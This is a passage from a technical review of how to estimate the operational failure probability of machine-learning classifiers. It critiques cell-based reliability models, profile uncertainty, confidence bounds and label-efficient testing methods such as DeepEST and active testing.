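| Dimensions | Squared error falls as | Extra data to cut it tenfold | Points needed to match 1,000 in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $n^{-2/3}$ | 32 times | 1,000 |
| 8 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times | 1 million |
| 16 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 times | 10 billion |

The last column omits constants, which depend on the shape of the density, so it gives only the order of magnitude. For comparison, MNIST has 70,000 images and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. Estimating the density from compressed images still takes far less data than estimating it from raw pixels. With the 784 pixels of a digit, halving the error would take about 10⁵⁹ times as much data.

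### How far a wrong profile can move the pmi

Suppose an assessor uses an estimated profile $Q$ when the true one is $P$. The classifier is the same under both, and so is the set $F$ of inputs it gets wrong. The total variation distance δ between two profiles is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Since $F$ is one such set,

$$|\lambda_P - \lambda_Q| = |P(F) - Q(F)| \le \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \delta$$

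An error of δ in the profile can therefore shift the pmi by up to δ. If the estimated profile gives a pmi of 0.0004, a claim of 0.001 is justified only if δ is at most 0.0006. An assessor who thinks that 20% of inputs arrive at night when the true figure is 22% has a δ of at least 0.02, twenty times the claimed pmi. With kernel estimates, δ falls only as $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, so cutting it tenfold takes 1,000 times the data in two dimensions and ten billion times in sixteen.

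The bound describes the worst case, in which the failures occur exactly where the profile is wrong. If the failure rates of all the cells lie between $a$ and $b$, the shift is at most $\delta(b-a)$. With the error rates from the earlier example, 0.1% by day and 5% by night, the mistake of two percentage points moves λ by about 0.001. If an assessor has good evidence that no kind of input fails more than 2% of the time, a δ of 0.05 moves λ by at most the same amount. Without such evidence, $b$ could be as high as 1.

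Random errors in the weights also tend to cancel when the weighted cells are summed. The sum is the same, apart from rounding to the grid, as the average of a blurred map of the classifier's errors over the recorded inputs. Its random error therefore shrinks as more inputs are recorded, as with any sample mean. Errors caused by the blurring, or by differences between the recorded inputs and those the classifier will meet, don't cancel.

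### Data that do not come from operation

Training sets tend to be balanced, so that difference is often there from the start. Dong and colleagues assume for simplicity that their dataset is a sample from the operational profile, but acknowledge that this may not hold. A kernel density fitted to a balanced set estimates the balanced mixture, however many images the set contains.

Their remedy is to build a separate operational dataset from the records of similar earlier products, from simulation, or by reweighting existing data with expert knowledge. Reweighting is simple when only the class proportions are wrong. If a fifth of the training images show stop signs but only 1% of the signs on a robot's route are stop signs, each stop-sign hill is reduced to a twentieth of its height. Reweighting cannot add conditions that the training set lacks, such as glare on signs. Estimating a profile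 doesn't require labels, so unlabelled camera recordings can supply these missing inputs with little effort.

Before any operating data exist, the profile has to come from people who know the setting. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) presents a method for doing this for automatic trains. It starts with an ontology, a structured list of everything the system may encounter on and around the track and the attributes each thing can have. An expert then gives the probability of each attribute on its own and describes how the attributes depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

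The dependencies between conditions matter a great deal. If it rains 20% of the time and is dark 40% of the time, it could be both rainy and dark anywhere from 0 to 20% of the time, and independence would make it 8%. If a detector misses 5% of obstacles on rainy nights, those nights add between 0 and 0.01 to its failure probability. Wiesbrock's method lets an expert state such links once instead of maintaining a table of every combination, which would be impossible for a large domain. The expert's figures are still judgements, and the completed network has no more evidence behind it than they do.

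A simulator has a similar limit because its programmers choose how often each condition occurs. It is useful for learning what images a known mixture of conditions would produce.

### Ranges of plausible profiles

Since a profile is an estimate, a claim based on it should allow for its uncertainty. In 2020, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo assessed the reliability of software built from services using an uncertain profile, and Zhao and colleagues took from that work the idea of dividing the inputs into parts. But for images, Dong and colleagues assume that most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the balls, and they ignore the uncertainty in the weights. That assumption is hard to accept given the slow rates in 8 and 16 dimensions.

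Later work on language models keeps the uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an operational profile to weight a model's results on different kinds of task. In an example Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resembled the first test and 10% the second, the model would get about 87% of them right. With those proportions reversed, it would get about 59% right.

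Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, built on that approach and gave a formula for the weights. If $m_k$ of $M$ logged inputs are of kind $k$, the expected share of that kind lies between

$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is the strength given to prior opinion, often 1 or 2. The limits come from assigning all the prior opinion to other kinds or all of it to this one. With $s = 2$, a kind of input that never appeared among 1,000 logged inputs has an expected share of up to 0.002. If nobody has tested the classifier on that kind, it could add 0.002 to the pmi, which is already twice a claim of 0.001.

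The range is too narrow for a cautious claim because it covers only the choice of prior. For 20 night images out of 100, the formula gives 19.6% to 21.6%, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Tunctürk and colleagues did not try the formula on a real log. Their case study used three language models to read the hazard codes of chemicals from official web pages, and they declared that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with a single code. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range of the system's failure probability widened from 0.026 to 0.038. They concluded that evidence about the models limited the claim more than evidence about use. They also note that the number of codes is part of the correct answer, so sorting a log of requests this way would require already knowing the answers. The same difficulty arises whenever a classifier's profile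 is defined by true classes.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimated situation frequencies for a detector of objects in street scenes. They split 10,000 images by weather and time of day and recorded how many people the detector found in each situation. Overall it found 65.3% of 24,650 people, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Combining the situations gave the same 65.3% with about 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined figure includes uncertainty about how often each situation occurs and how well the detector performs in the rare ones. By their measure, the combined result is as uncertain as one based on about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. The two percentages had to match because the frequencies came from the same images, and the figure would be different in a city with more fog.

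### Keeping the profile up to date

A profile estimated before deployment can also go out of date. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the kernel density from the stream of incoming inputs and adding a detector for sudden changes, but they did not build this. Zhao recommends giving each profile a date, a list of the inputs it covers poorly and a rule for when to revise it, and judging it by how well it predicts later results.

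Herd and colleagues update the frequencies and the detection rates together. When the system is unsure which situation it is in, it divides each result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the weather is 80% likely to be rainy and 20% likely to be dry, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. They found that putting results in the wrong situation makes performance in rare situations look better than it is. Assigning clear-day results to fog at dawn visibly raised the estimate there, because there were few real observations to offset them.

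Changes in frequency also take longest to detect for rare kinds of input. If a kind of input rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, there is still a 37% chance that the next 1,000 inputs contain none. Using a shorter window makes the estimates respond faster to changes in common kinds of input, but makes a change like this one even harder to detect.

### Using the profile to find bugs

The profile also helps in deciding which errors to fix. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, define operational adversarial examples as those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. Even a natural-looking adversarial example does not qualify if the scene it shows rarely occurs. They leave out deliberate attacks. They propose a loop that learns the profile, chooses starting images that are both common and likely to cause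 errors, searches around them for natural-looking images that the classifier gets wrong, retrains the classifier on those images, and reassesses its reliability.

Huang and colleagues later built the search, which multiplies the compressed-space density of each image by a quick prediction of how fragile the classifier is around it and starts from the images with the highest products. One predictor uses how steeply the classifier's loss changes with the input. The other uses how close the network's output for the image is to its output for an image of another class. Across five datasets, the absolute correlation between these predictors and measured robustness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. From each starting image, an evolutionary algorithm generates altered copies inside the ball, first to find any misclassified image and then to find misclassified images that look closer to the original.

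A rough profile is good enough for finding errors. If the density ranks the images badly, the testers waste some effort on unlikely errors, but the errors they find are still real, and they aren't estimating a failure probability. The same ranking would bias a reliability estimate, because it deliberately favours images on which the classifier is weak.

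## Combining the cells into one failure probability

Each cell now has an estimated error rate and an estimated weight, and each estimate has a variance. The last step of the cell-based model merges them into one figure for λ and an upper bound that an assessor can quote. With exact numbers, λ would simply be the weighted sum of the cells' errors. Dong and colleagues treat every $\lambda_i$ and every $Op_i$ as an independent random quantity, which gives λ a mean and a variance:

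$$E[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} E[\lambda_i]\,E[Op_i]$$

$$V[\lambda] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( E[\lambda_i]^2\, V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]^2\, V[\lambda_i] + V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i] \Big)$$

The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often inputs land in the cell, and the second from uncertainty about the error rate there. The third is usually tiny. For example, a cell with a weight of 0.00003 (standard deviation 0.000001) and an unastuteness of 0.012 (standard deviation 0.0034) adds 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ to λ. The standard deviation of that contribution is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, nearly all of it from the second term.

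Because λ is a sum of thousands of small terms, Dong and colleagues approximate its distribution by a normal one and take as their upper bound

$$U = E[\lambda] + z\sqrt{V[\lambda]}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 97.5% confidence. The normal distribution describes how far the estimate would scatter if the assessor recorded new inputs and drew new samples, provided that the model's other assumptions hold.

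### Weights that rise and fall together

The sampling errors in the cells' error rates are independent, as assumed, because the computer draws separate points in every cell, but the errors in the weights are not. The true weights add up to 1, so if some estimates are too low, others must be too high. The kernel estimate has the opposite effect on cells close together. One recorded input raises the weights of cells up to about fifty cells away in every direction, so neighbouring weights are too high or too low together. The variance formula leaves out all of these correlations.

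For example, suppose the classifier in the 250 × 250 grid misclassifies every input in one column of cells through the middle of the square and no others, and that inputs are spread evenly, so λ is 0.004. With 1,000 recorded inputs and the published bandwidth of 0.2, each weight has a standard deviation of about 3%. The formula treats the 250 weights in the column as independent, so their errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation of λ comes out as 0.000008. The errors are actually strongly correlated, and the correct figure is about 0.00007, roughly nine times as large.

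The estimate is also biased. Smoothing pushes some of the probability out of the square, so the average estimate in this example is 0.0033. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would give 0.0047. Either way, the error is about 0.0007, nearly ninety times the standard deviation given by the formula. Collecting more data at the same bandwidth would not reduce this error.

Labelling mistakes also cluster. Where the classifier is wrong across a patch of empty cells, its own vote gives them all the wrong label, and $V[\lambda_i]$ includes none of the uncertainty about these labels.

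### Results on points in a square

Zhao and colleagues published results in 2021 for three datasets whose inputs are pairs of numbers, and the journal version repeats these results. The classifiers are random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, rather than neural networks. The plain average in the table weights every cell equally, as if all inputs were equally common.

| Dataset | Test error | Plain average over cells | Mean of λ | "Variance" as printed | 97.5% bound |
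|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 |

In the running example, weighting raises the estimate by a factor of 1.6, because the mistakes lie where inputs are most common. In the sparse dataset the inputs are spread more evenly, so weighting makes little difference.

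The bounds don't follow from the printed variances. For the running example, the formula gives 0.004891 + 1.96 × √0.000004, or about 0.0088. The printed bound of 0.004899 is the mean plus 1.96 times the printed variance, without the square root. The same is true of the other two rows, allowing for rounding. The accepted manuscript of the journal article has the formula with the square root and the same numbers. Either the bounds are far too low, or the variance column actually holds standard deviations.

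The size of the numbers suggests that the error is in the heading. A kernel density with a bandwidth of 0.2 can never exceed 3.98, the height of one kernel at its centre, so its variance is at most 3.96. Multiplying by the square of the cell's area limits the variance of any weight to about 10⁻⁹. The sum of the squared error rates over all cells cannot exceed the sum of the error rates, which is 62,500 × 0.002982, or 186. The weights can therefore contribute at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the variance of λ, and with 100 or more samples per cell, the sampling errors add less than 10⁻⁸.

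A variance of 0.000004 is about twenty times larger than the formula allows, whereas a standard deviation of 0.000004 is quite plausible. So Dong and colleagues' formula probably gives a bound of 0.004899, and 0.0088 comes from treating the figure as a variance, as the heading labels it. Omitting the links between weights still makes the bound too tight, but even a standard deviation nine times larger would raise it only to about 0.00496.

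### A bound below the test error

All three bounds are lower than the test error. In the running example, the classifier got 1.8% of test points wrong, but the model's upper bound on λ is 0.49% with 97.5% confidence. Siemens Mobility specifies that the data in its challenge are independent, representative and correctly labelled, so the test set should follow the operational profile, which makes its error rate a direct estimate of λ. If λ were 0.49%, the chance of 18 or more errors in a test set of 1,000 would be about four in a million.

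Robustness can't explain the gap, although Dong and colleagues say that the low average error in the cells means the classifier is robust. A robust classifier that is wrong about a test point is usually wrong about everything near it, so its mistakes should fill whole cells and raise the average.

The vote that labels empty cells is the likelier explanation. The random forest in the running example classifies 99.95% of its training points correctly, so the cells that contain training points show few errors. Most of its mistakes on new points must fall between the training points, where most cells are empty and take their labels from the classifier. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the model records no errors there. This would also explain why the test error in the table is about ten times the mean of λ for the sparse data but only one and a half times for the dense data,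 where fewer mistakes can go uncounted in empty regions.

The errors the model does record may have little to do with actual mistakes. A random forest divides the square with horizontal and vertical edges. An edge that crosses a cell at a random position leaves, on average, a quarter of the cell on its smaller side, and in an empty cell the vote counts that quarter as errors. With cells 0.004 wide, edges of total length $L$ add $0.004L/4$, or $0.001L$, to the plain average. Edges with a total length of about three times the side of the square would produce the whole reported average of 0.002982, even if every answer were right.

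An assessor can test for errors that come only from edges crossing cells by repeating the calculation with cells half as wide. Those errors would halve, while real errors in correctly labelled cells would stay the same.

Smoothing may also explain part of the gap, since it flattens the peak in the profile where the mistakes lie. But even if the true weights there were twice the estimates, the mean would rise only to about 0.0098, little more than half the test error.

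### Sampling balls instead of adding up cells

For images, the number of cells is astronomical, so Dong and colleagues draw $k$ balls at random from those centred on their reconstructed images. They estimate the unastuteness of each ball and combine the results in a weighted average, with the estimated density of each ball as its weight $w_i$:

$$E[\lambda] = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad V[\lambda] = \frac{1}{k-1}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i} - E[\lambda]^2\right)$$

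The first formula, which they describe as unbiased, is only approximately unbiased when the weights are unequal, and only for large samples. If the assessor draws a single ball, its weight cancels and the estimate is that ball's error rate, so the average over many such draws would be the plain mean, not the weighted one.

A more serious fault of the variance formula is that it divides by $k-1$ whatever the weights are, as if every ball were equally informative. Suppose an assessor draws 100 balls. One has a weight of 99 and an unastuteness of 0, and the other 99 each have a weight of 1 and an unastuteness of 0.1. The weighted mean is 0.05, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.005 and a 97.5% bound of 0.06.

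Half of that estimate rests on one ball. If the assessor had drawn a different heavy ball, with an unastuteness of 0.4, the mean would have been 0.25. The usual approximation for a ratio of weighted sums uses squared weights,

$$V[\lambda] \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(\lambda_i - E[\lambda])^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

and gives a standard deviation of 0.025, five times as large, and a bound of about 0.10. The quantity $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ shows how many equally weighted balls the sample is worth. Here it is about four, and an assessor who reported it next to $k$ would warn readers that the bound is too tight. Even the corrected variance relies on the heavy balls in the sample being typical, and one heavy ball can't establish that.

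The normal approximation is also not conservative when errors are rare. If 1,000 equally weighted balls all have an estimated unastuteness of zero, the mean and variance are both zero, so the 97.5% bound on λ is exactly zero. But at the same confidence, that result is consistent with the classifier always being wrong in up to 0.37% of balls.

The variance measures only the randomness from sampling the balls, so sampling more of them moves the bound towards the mean whether or not the mean is right.

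### Two estimates for one digit classifier

Both papers assess what appears to be the same normally trained network for the MNIST handwritten digits, with a test error of 0.0235. Zhao and colleagues estimated its pmi as 0.0365 in 2021, using only the most probable cells and giving no variance. The journal version, which uses 70,000 images, gives 0.000474, lower by a factor of 77. The test error lies between the two estimates. An assessor who needed a pmi of at most 0.01 would reject the network on the first estimate and accept it on the second.

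The 70,000 images are all of MNIST, including its 60,000 training images. This network misclassified 0.51% of its training images, so its error rate over all 70,000 is about 0.77%, a third of its test error rate. A classifier's errors on its training images are a poor guide to its errors on new inputs, but including those images explains only a small part of the difference.

The low failure probability comes mostly from the weights. Dong and colleagues report a plain average over the balls that is higher than the test error. If that average is at least 0.0235 and the weighted average is 0.000474, the errors must lie in balls that weigh, on average, a fiftieth of the mean or less. Perhaps a few tight clusters of simple digits, such as upright 1s, dominate the total. MNIST contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, so such dominance would not reflect how common those digits are in use. The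 uneven weights must therefore come from the shape of the compressed space. They also give dense regions too much influence, because the balls are already a sample from the data.

With 70,000 balls, the 97.5% bound from the variance formula is at most about 0.00064, because unastuteness cannot exceed 1. Even this maximum is 37 times lower than the error rate on the test images.

For the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the estimates are instead too high, at 0.2344 in 2021 and 0.3152 in the journal version, against a test error of 0.085. The likely cause is the pixel noise inside the balls, which is harsher than anything in the test photographs. With 25,000 balls, the formula puts the bound at most 0.006 above the mean of 0.3152. Both the test error and the 2021 estimate differ from that mean by far more than 0.006.

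A high estimate is on the safe side, but an assessor can't know in advance whether the model's estimate will be too high or too low. If the test sets represent actual use, the estimate was about fifty times too low for digits and nearly four times too high for photographs.

### Networks trained against attack

Dong and colleagues also applied the model to adversarially trained networks. They report that adversarial training lowered both the plain average and the weighted estimate for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater robot's images. Based on results for a ground vehicle's traffic-sign images, they warn that it can also harm reliability. Test error fell slightly on MNIST, from 0.0235 to 0.0212, but nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.0854 to 0.1628.

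For the photographs, the model's estimates and the test error rank the two networks in opposite orders. The better choice for an operator depends on the inputs. The adversarially trained network would be better if the camera often adds heavy pixel noise, but it would make almost twice as many mistakes as the other network on pictures like those in the test set.

Dong and colleagues found that the plain average for robust networks was lower than their test error, which is odd. A robust network that misclassifies a test image should also misclassify nearly everything in the ball around it, so an average over test images should be close to the 16% test error. Including training images in the average would explain the lower result. The adversarially trained network misclassified only 0.13% of the training images, and its error rate over all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 50,000 are for training,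 is about 2.8%.

Dong and colleagues also checked the method on CORONET, the hospital admission tool for cancer patients with COVID-19, which uses a random forest. They compared the reliability model's result with 100,000 random samples. A sample of that size can estimate a failure probability of 0.01 to within about 0.0006, so it is a good test of the arithmetic that combines the balls. It tests the reliability model's assumptions only if the samples and their correct labels come from another source, because samples drawn from the same fitted density and labelled by the same rule would reproduce any mistake in the density or the rule.

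### Is reliability a product?

Zhao and colleagues summed up the idea behind the model as "reliability = generalisability × robustness". Dong and colleagues repeat it more cautiously, as a way of thinking about the pmi. Under this formula, the "dog" classifier is unreliable because it generalises badly, even though its robustness is 1.

The published results are inconsistent with the equation reliability = accuracy × robustness. Robustness is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so reliability cannot exceed accuracy. But the journal's estimate of the digit network's reliability is 0.9995, while its test accuracy is 0.9765, which would require a robustness of 1.02. The reliability estimates for all three synthetic datasets also exceed test accuracy.

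The two factors also overlap. If a network gets 90% of test images right and keeps its answer under small changes 90% of the time, the product is 81%. Its actual accuracy on slightly changed images could be as low as 80%, if every fragile answer goes from right to wrong, or as high as 100%, if the fragile answers are exactly the wrong ones and every change corrects them. The product is right when fragility is unrelated to correctness and changes never turn a wrong answer into a right one. In practice, though, fragile and wrong answers both tend to occur near the boundaries between classes.

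How well the slogan holds also depends on the test set. If the test images are a random sample from the operational profile, they already include the blur, noise and odd lighting that occur in use. Accuracy on them is then the reliability, and multiplying by robustness counts those disturbances twice. The slogan makes more sense when the test images are clean and operational ones are not. Even then, the model multiplies within each cell and adds up the results, rather than multiplying two overall scores.

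### From an upper bound to a prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference needs a statement of the form "θ confidence that λ is at most ε", and the cell-based model produces one of the same form. Dong and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues before them, present the model as a source of the prior knowledge that the earlier Bayesian work needed, but neither paper runs the Bayesian update.

In the running example, the obvious choice is ε = 0.0049 and θ = 0.975. Suppose the claim is that λ is at most 0.01, with 95% confidence. The prior odds in favour are 39 to 1, and 95% confidence requires only 19 to 1. The formula for the number of failure-free tests therefore gives a negative result, and the assessor accepts the classifier without any operational testing, although it misclassified 1.8% of its test points.

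The error here is in the stated belief, not in the mathematics of conservative inference. If the 1.8% came from 18 errors in 1,000 points, and the assessor entered them as operational evidence, the confidence that λ is at most 0.01 would fall from 97.5% to at most about 0.1%. An assessor who sees such a large drop should re-examine the argument that produced the prior.

### Why 97.5% confidence is not a 97.5% probability

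The 97.5% in the bound, like the 95% attached to a clean test run, describes how often a procedure succeeds. If the assumptions hold, 97.5% of repetitions with new data will give a bound above the true λ. The θ in a prior belief is instead a probability about one particular classifier, given everything the assessor knows about it.

Even when every assumption holds, a bound's confidence level can be far from the probability that the bound is correct. For example, suppose only 20 of 1,000 classifiers have a pmi of 0.0049 or less. A valid 97.5% procedure may give a bound of 0.0049 or lower to 2.5% of the other 980, which is 24 or 25 classifiers. If it also gives such a bound to all 20 good ones, fewer than half of the classifiers with such a bound will have a pmi of 0.0049 or less. A θ of 0.975 would be far too high for any of them. The right value depends on how common good classifiers are,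 which the cell-based model does not include.

Doubt about the assumptions lowers θ further. The 97.5% depends on the cell labels being right, inputs being uniform within each cell, the fitted density matching use and the weights being independent. An assessor who thinks there is a 60% probability that all of these hold closely enough, and is willing to treat the 97.5% as a probability in that case, can justify a θ of about 0.585. The claim then needs 507 failure-free operational inputs, while the classical method needs 299. With ε at 0.0049, the prior belief reduces the number of tests below the classical 299 only if θ is above about 0.80.

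The recorded inputs used to estimate the density and label the cells have already influenced ε and θ, so counting them again as operational tests would use the same evidence twice. The update needs new inputs that played no part in the model, and a trustworthy source of labels for them.

A better basis for θ would be how often the model's bounds have been correct. The published record is poor, since all three 97.5% bounds on synthetic data were below the test error. The result for the dense data might be due to chance, depending on the size of the test set, but the other two are very hard to explain that way.

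A longer record would be easy to build with Siemens Mobility's challenge, because its players can generate as many correctly labelled points as they want. Someone could train 29 classifiers on different datasets, compute a bound for each, and compare it with the error rate on a million fresh points, which would estimate λ to within about 0.0003. If all 29 bounds held, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the procedure gives a correct bound for at least 90% of such classifiers. This would not show that the procedure works for images, where the assumptions about the labels, the density and the noise inside each ball are less well supported.

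## Estimating the same probability from labelled operational inputs

The cell-based model's 97.5% bounds on synthetic data were all below the share of test points that the classifiers got wrong. An assessor can instead estimate the probability directly by recording inputs in operation, having people label a random sample of them, and counting the classifier's mistakes. This requires no cells, fitted density or assumption about noise, but the labels cost money.

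### An exact bound with a few errors

A clean run has a one-line formula, but most classifiers make some errors in any large sample. The assessor then asks how high λ would have to be for so few errors to be a surprise. With $k$ errors among $n$ inputs, the upper bound $U$ at confidence $c$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = 1-c$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. With $k=0$ it reduces to the formula for a clean run.

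Suppose a classifier makes 3 errors on 1,000 inputs. If λ were 0.00774, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three errors would be 0.0004, 0.0033, 0.0128 and 0.0333, which add up to about 0.05. The assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that λ is at most 0.00774, about two and a half times the observed error rate. A normal approximation gives an upper bound of 0.0058, but the actual confidence in that bound is only about 84%.

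| Errors in 1,000 inputs | Exact 95% bound | Normal approximation | Inputs needed to claim 0.001 with that many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0026 | about 4,740 |
| 3 | 0.0077 | 0.0058 | about 7,750 |
| 10 | 0.0169 | 0.0152 | about 16,960 |

Whatever the true λ, at least 95% of such samples give an exact bound at or above it, provided that the assessor fixes the sample size in advance, the recorded inputs are representative of operation, and the labels are correct. Label errors matter more as the classifier improves. If annotators mislabel 0.3% of images, a perfect classifier will appear to make about 3 errors in 1,000. If annotators make the same mistakes as the classifier, those errors go uncounted.

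The number of labels needed does not depend on how many images are possible, because the formula contains only $n$ and $k$. For example, 299 inputs classified without error support the same claim for digits as for photographs. Zhao and colleagues are therefore mistaken to give the size of the image population as one reason that methods of this kind need large samples. They are right that a good classifier rarely makes errors and that bounding the probability of a rare error takes many labels.

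### Matching the sample to the network's internal features

Some labels are very expensive. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to check a purchased tumour classifier on its own patients. The hospital has plenty of unlabelled scans, but labelling one correctly may require a biopsy, so it has to decide which few to label.

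Their idea is to find some observable feature $Z$ of the inputs that is related to the errors. If $y$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, its variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid Z)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid Z])$$

The second part comes from differences in error rate between kinds of input. A sample with the same mix of $Z$ as the whole collection removes it, so the estimate varies less for the same number of labels. The reduction depends on how well $Z$ predicts errors. If half the inputs have an error rate of 0.1% and the other half 5%, matching the mix removes only 2.4% of the variance.

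The obvious choice for $Z$ is the classifier's own confidence. Li and colleagues split the inputs into the most confident 80%, the next 10% and the last 10%, and gave these groups 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. On three handwritten-digit networks, the variance was 0.20 to 0.38 times that of random sampling. They then trained networks on digits with two classes swapped, such as 8 and 0, and the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling. If confidence is unrelated to errors, the expected factor is $0.8^2/0.2 + 0.1^2/0.4 + 0.1^2/0.4 = 3.25$, because 20% of the labels have to represent 80% of the inputs.

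Their preferred method uses the network's last hidden layer, the values it computes just before its answer. It divides each neuron's range into 20 sections and starts with 30 random inputs. Then it repeatedly tries 300 random groups of five and adds the one that brings the sample's distribution over the sections closest to that of the whole collection. The estimate is the plain error rate in the sample. Across 20 experiments on digits, steering angles and photographs, with 35 to 180 labels, the estimate's variance was 0.375 to 0.708 times that of random sampling, so the method needs about half as many labels for the same precision. The weakest result, 0.708, was for the most accurate network, which had 98.7% accuracy.

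A sample chosen this way isn't random, so the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, but their argument holds only if the sample matches the whole distribution exactly, which 180 inputs cannot do for hundreds of neurons. The saving has also been hard to reproduce. In a later comparison with 200 labels, the method was less precise than random sampling on three of five networks, about as precise on one, and 2.5 times as precise on the other.

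### Looking for mistakes and correcting with weights

That comparison comes from Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, who took the opposite approach. Their method, DeepEST, deliberately labels inputs that the classifier probably got wrong and then corrects for having done so. In its simplest form, the correction divides each error by the probability of drawing it. If each draw picks input $i$ from a collection of $N$ with probability $\pi_i$, the estimate is

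$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{N\pi_i}$$

Suppose 10,000 recorded inputs include 1,000 doubtful ones with a 10% error rate and 9,000 confident ones with a 0.1% error rate, so λ is 0.0109. An assessor with 200 labels uses half on each group, then weights each error by 0.2 in the doubtful group and 1.8 in the confident group. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.0042, compared with 0.0073 for random sampling, and the assessor finds about ten errors instead of two. But a single error in the confident group adds 0.009 to the estimate, nearly doubling it.

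DeepEST also adapts as it goes. After a random first input, it picks input $i$ at step $k$ with probability

$$q_{k,i} = 0.8\,\frac{W_i}{\sum_h W_h} + \frac{0.2}{N-n_k}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of inputs already labelled, $W_i$ is the total weight linking input $i$ to them, and the sum runs over the inputs not yet labelled. The weights are suspicion scores, based on low confidence, on distance from the training data or on both. Most of the time the method follows suspicion, and a fifth of the time it draws at random. Each step gives its own estimate, and the final one is their average:

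$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\Big(F_k + \frac{y_i}{q_{k,i}}\Big), \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\Big(y_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} z_k\Big)$$

The $F_k$ errors found so far are counted exactly, and the second term estimates how many remain. An error not flagged by any score can have a $q$ as low as $0.2/(N-n_k)$, so with 200 labels one such error can add as much as 0.025 to the estimate.

Guerriero and colleagues ran each method 30 times with 200 labels on five networks, using the 10,000 test images of each dataset (digits for MNIST, photographs for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) as the operational collection. The table compares DeepEST with random sampling. A precision above 1 means that DeepEST had a smaller squared error.

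| Network accuracy and dataset | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence score | Errors found: combined score | Relative precision: confidence score | Relative precision: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.05%, MNIST | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| 98.68%, MNIST | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| 80.66%, CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| 93.59%, CIFAR-10 | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
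| 70.48%, CIFAR-100 | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The score that found the most errors gave a worse estimate than random sampling on every network. The combined score gave a better estimate than random sampling on three networks and a worse one on two, although with 30 runs a ratio between about one half and two could be due to chance.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a later study by the same researchers, tested eight methods on nine newly trained classifiers. DeepEST still exposed many more errors than random sampling but gave some of the worst accuracy estimates, while most of the other methods were about as accurate as random sampling. DeepEST was designed for rare errors, and these classifiers were right on between 57% and 95% of inputs, which may explain part of the difference. Another method occasionally gave wildly inaccurate estimates, which happened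 whenever it sampled an input that the classifier had got wrong with high confidence.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026), a replication on language models that classify computer code, supports the same conclusion. It compared 13 strategies on 17 models with 200 labels. DeepEST's typical error was usually more than twice that of random sampling. Two strategies did reliably better than random sampling. Both group the inputs by a suspicion score, sample at random within each group and weight the results by group size. In detecting duplicated code, their typical error was about 0.02, against 0.025 for random sampling, so they would need roughly a third fewer labels for the same error.

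Recent work on language models keeps the weighting but focuses more on predicting the errors. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second model, often smaller than the one under test, to choose which inputs to label, and find that the second model does not need updating as labels arrive. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate text. Neyman allocation gives each group of inputs labels in proportion to its size and to how much the errors vary within it. The approximate version came close to the theoretical best on several benchmarks.

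### Adding machine labels to human ones

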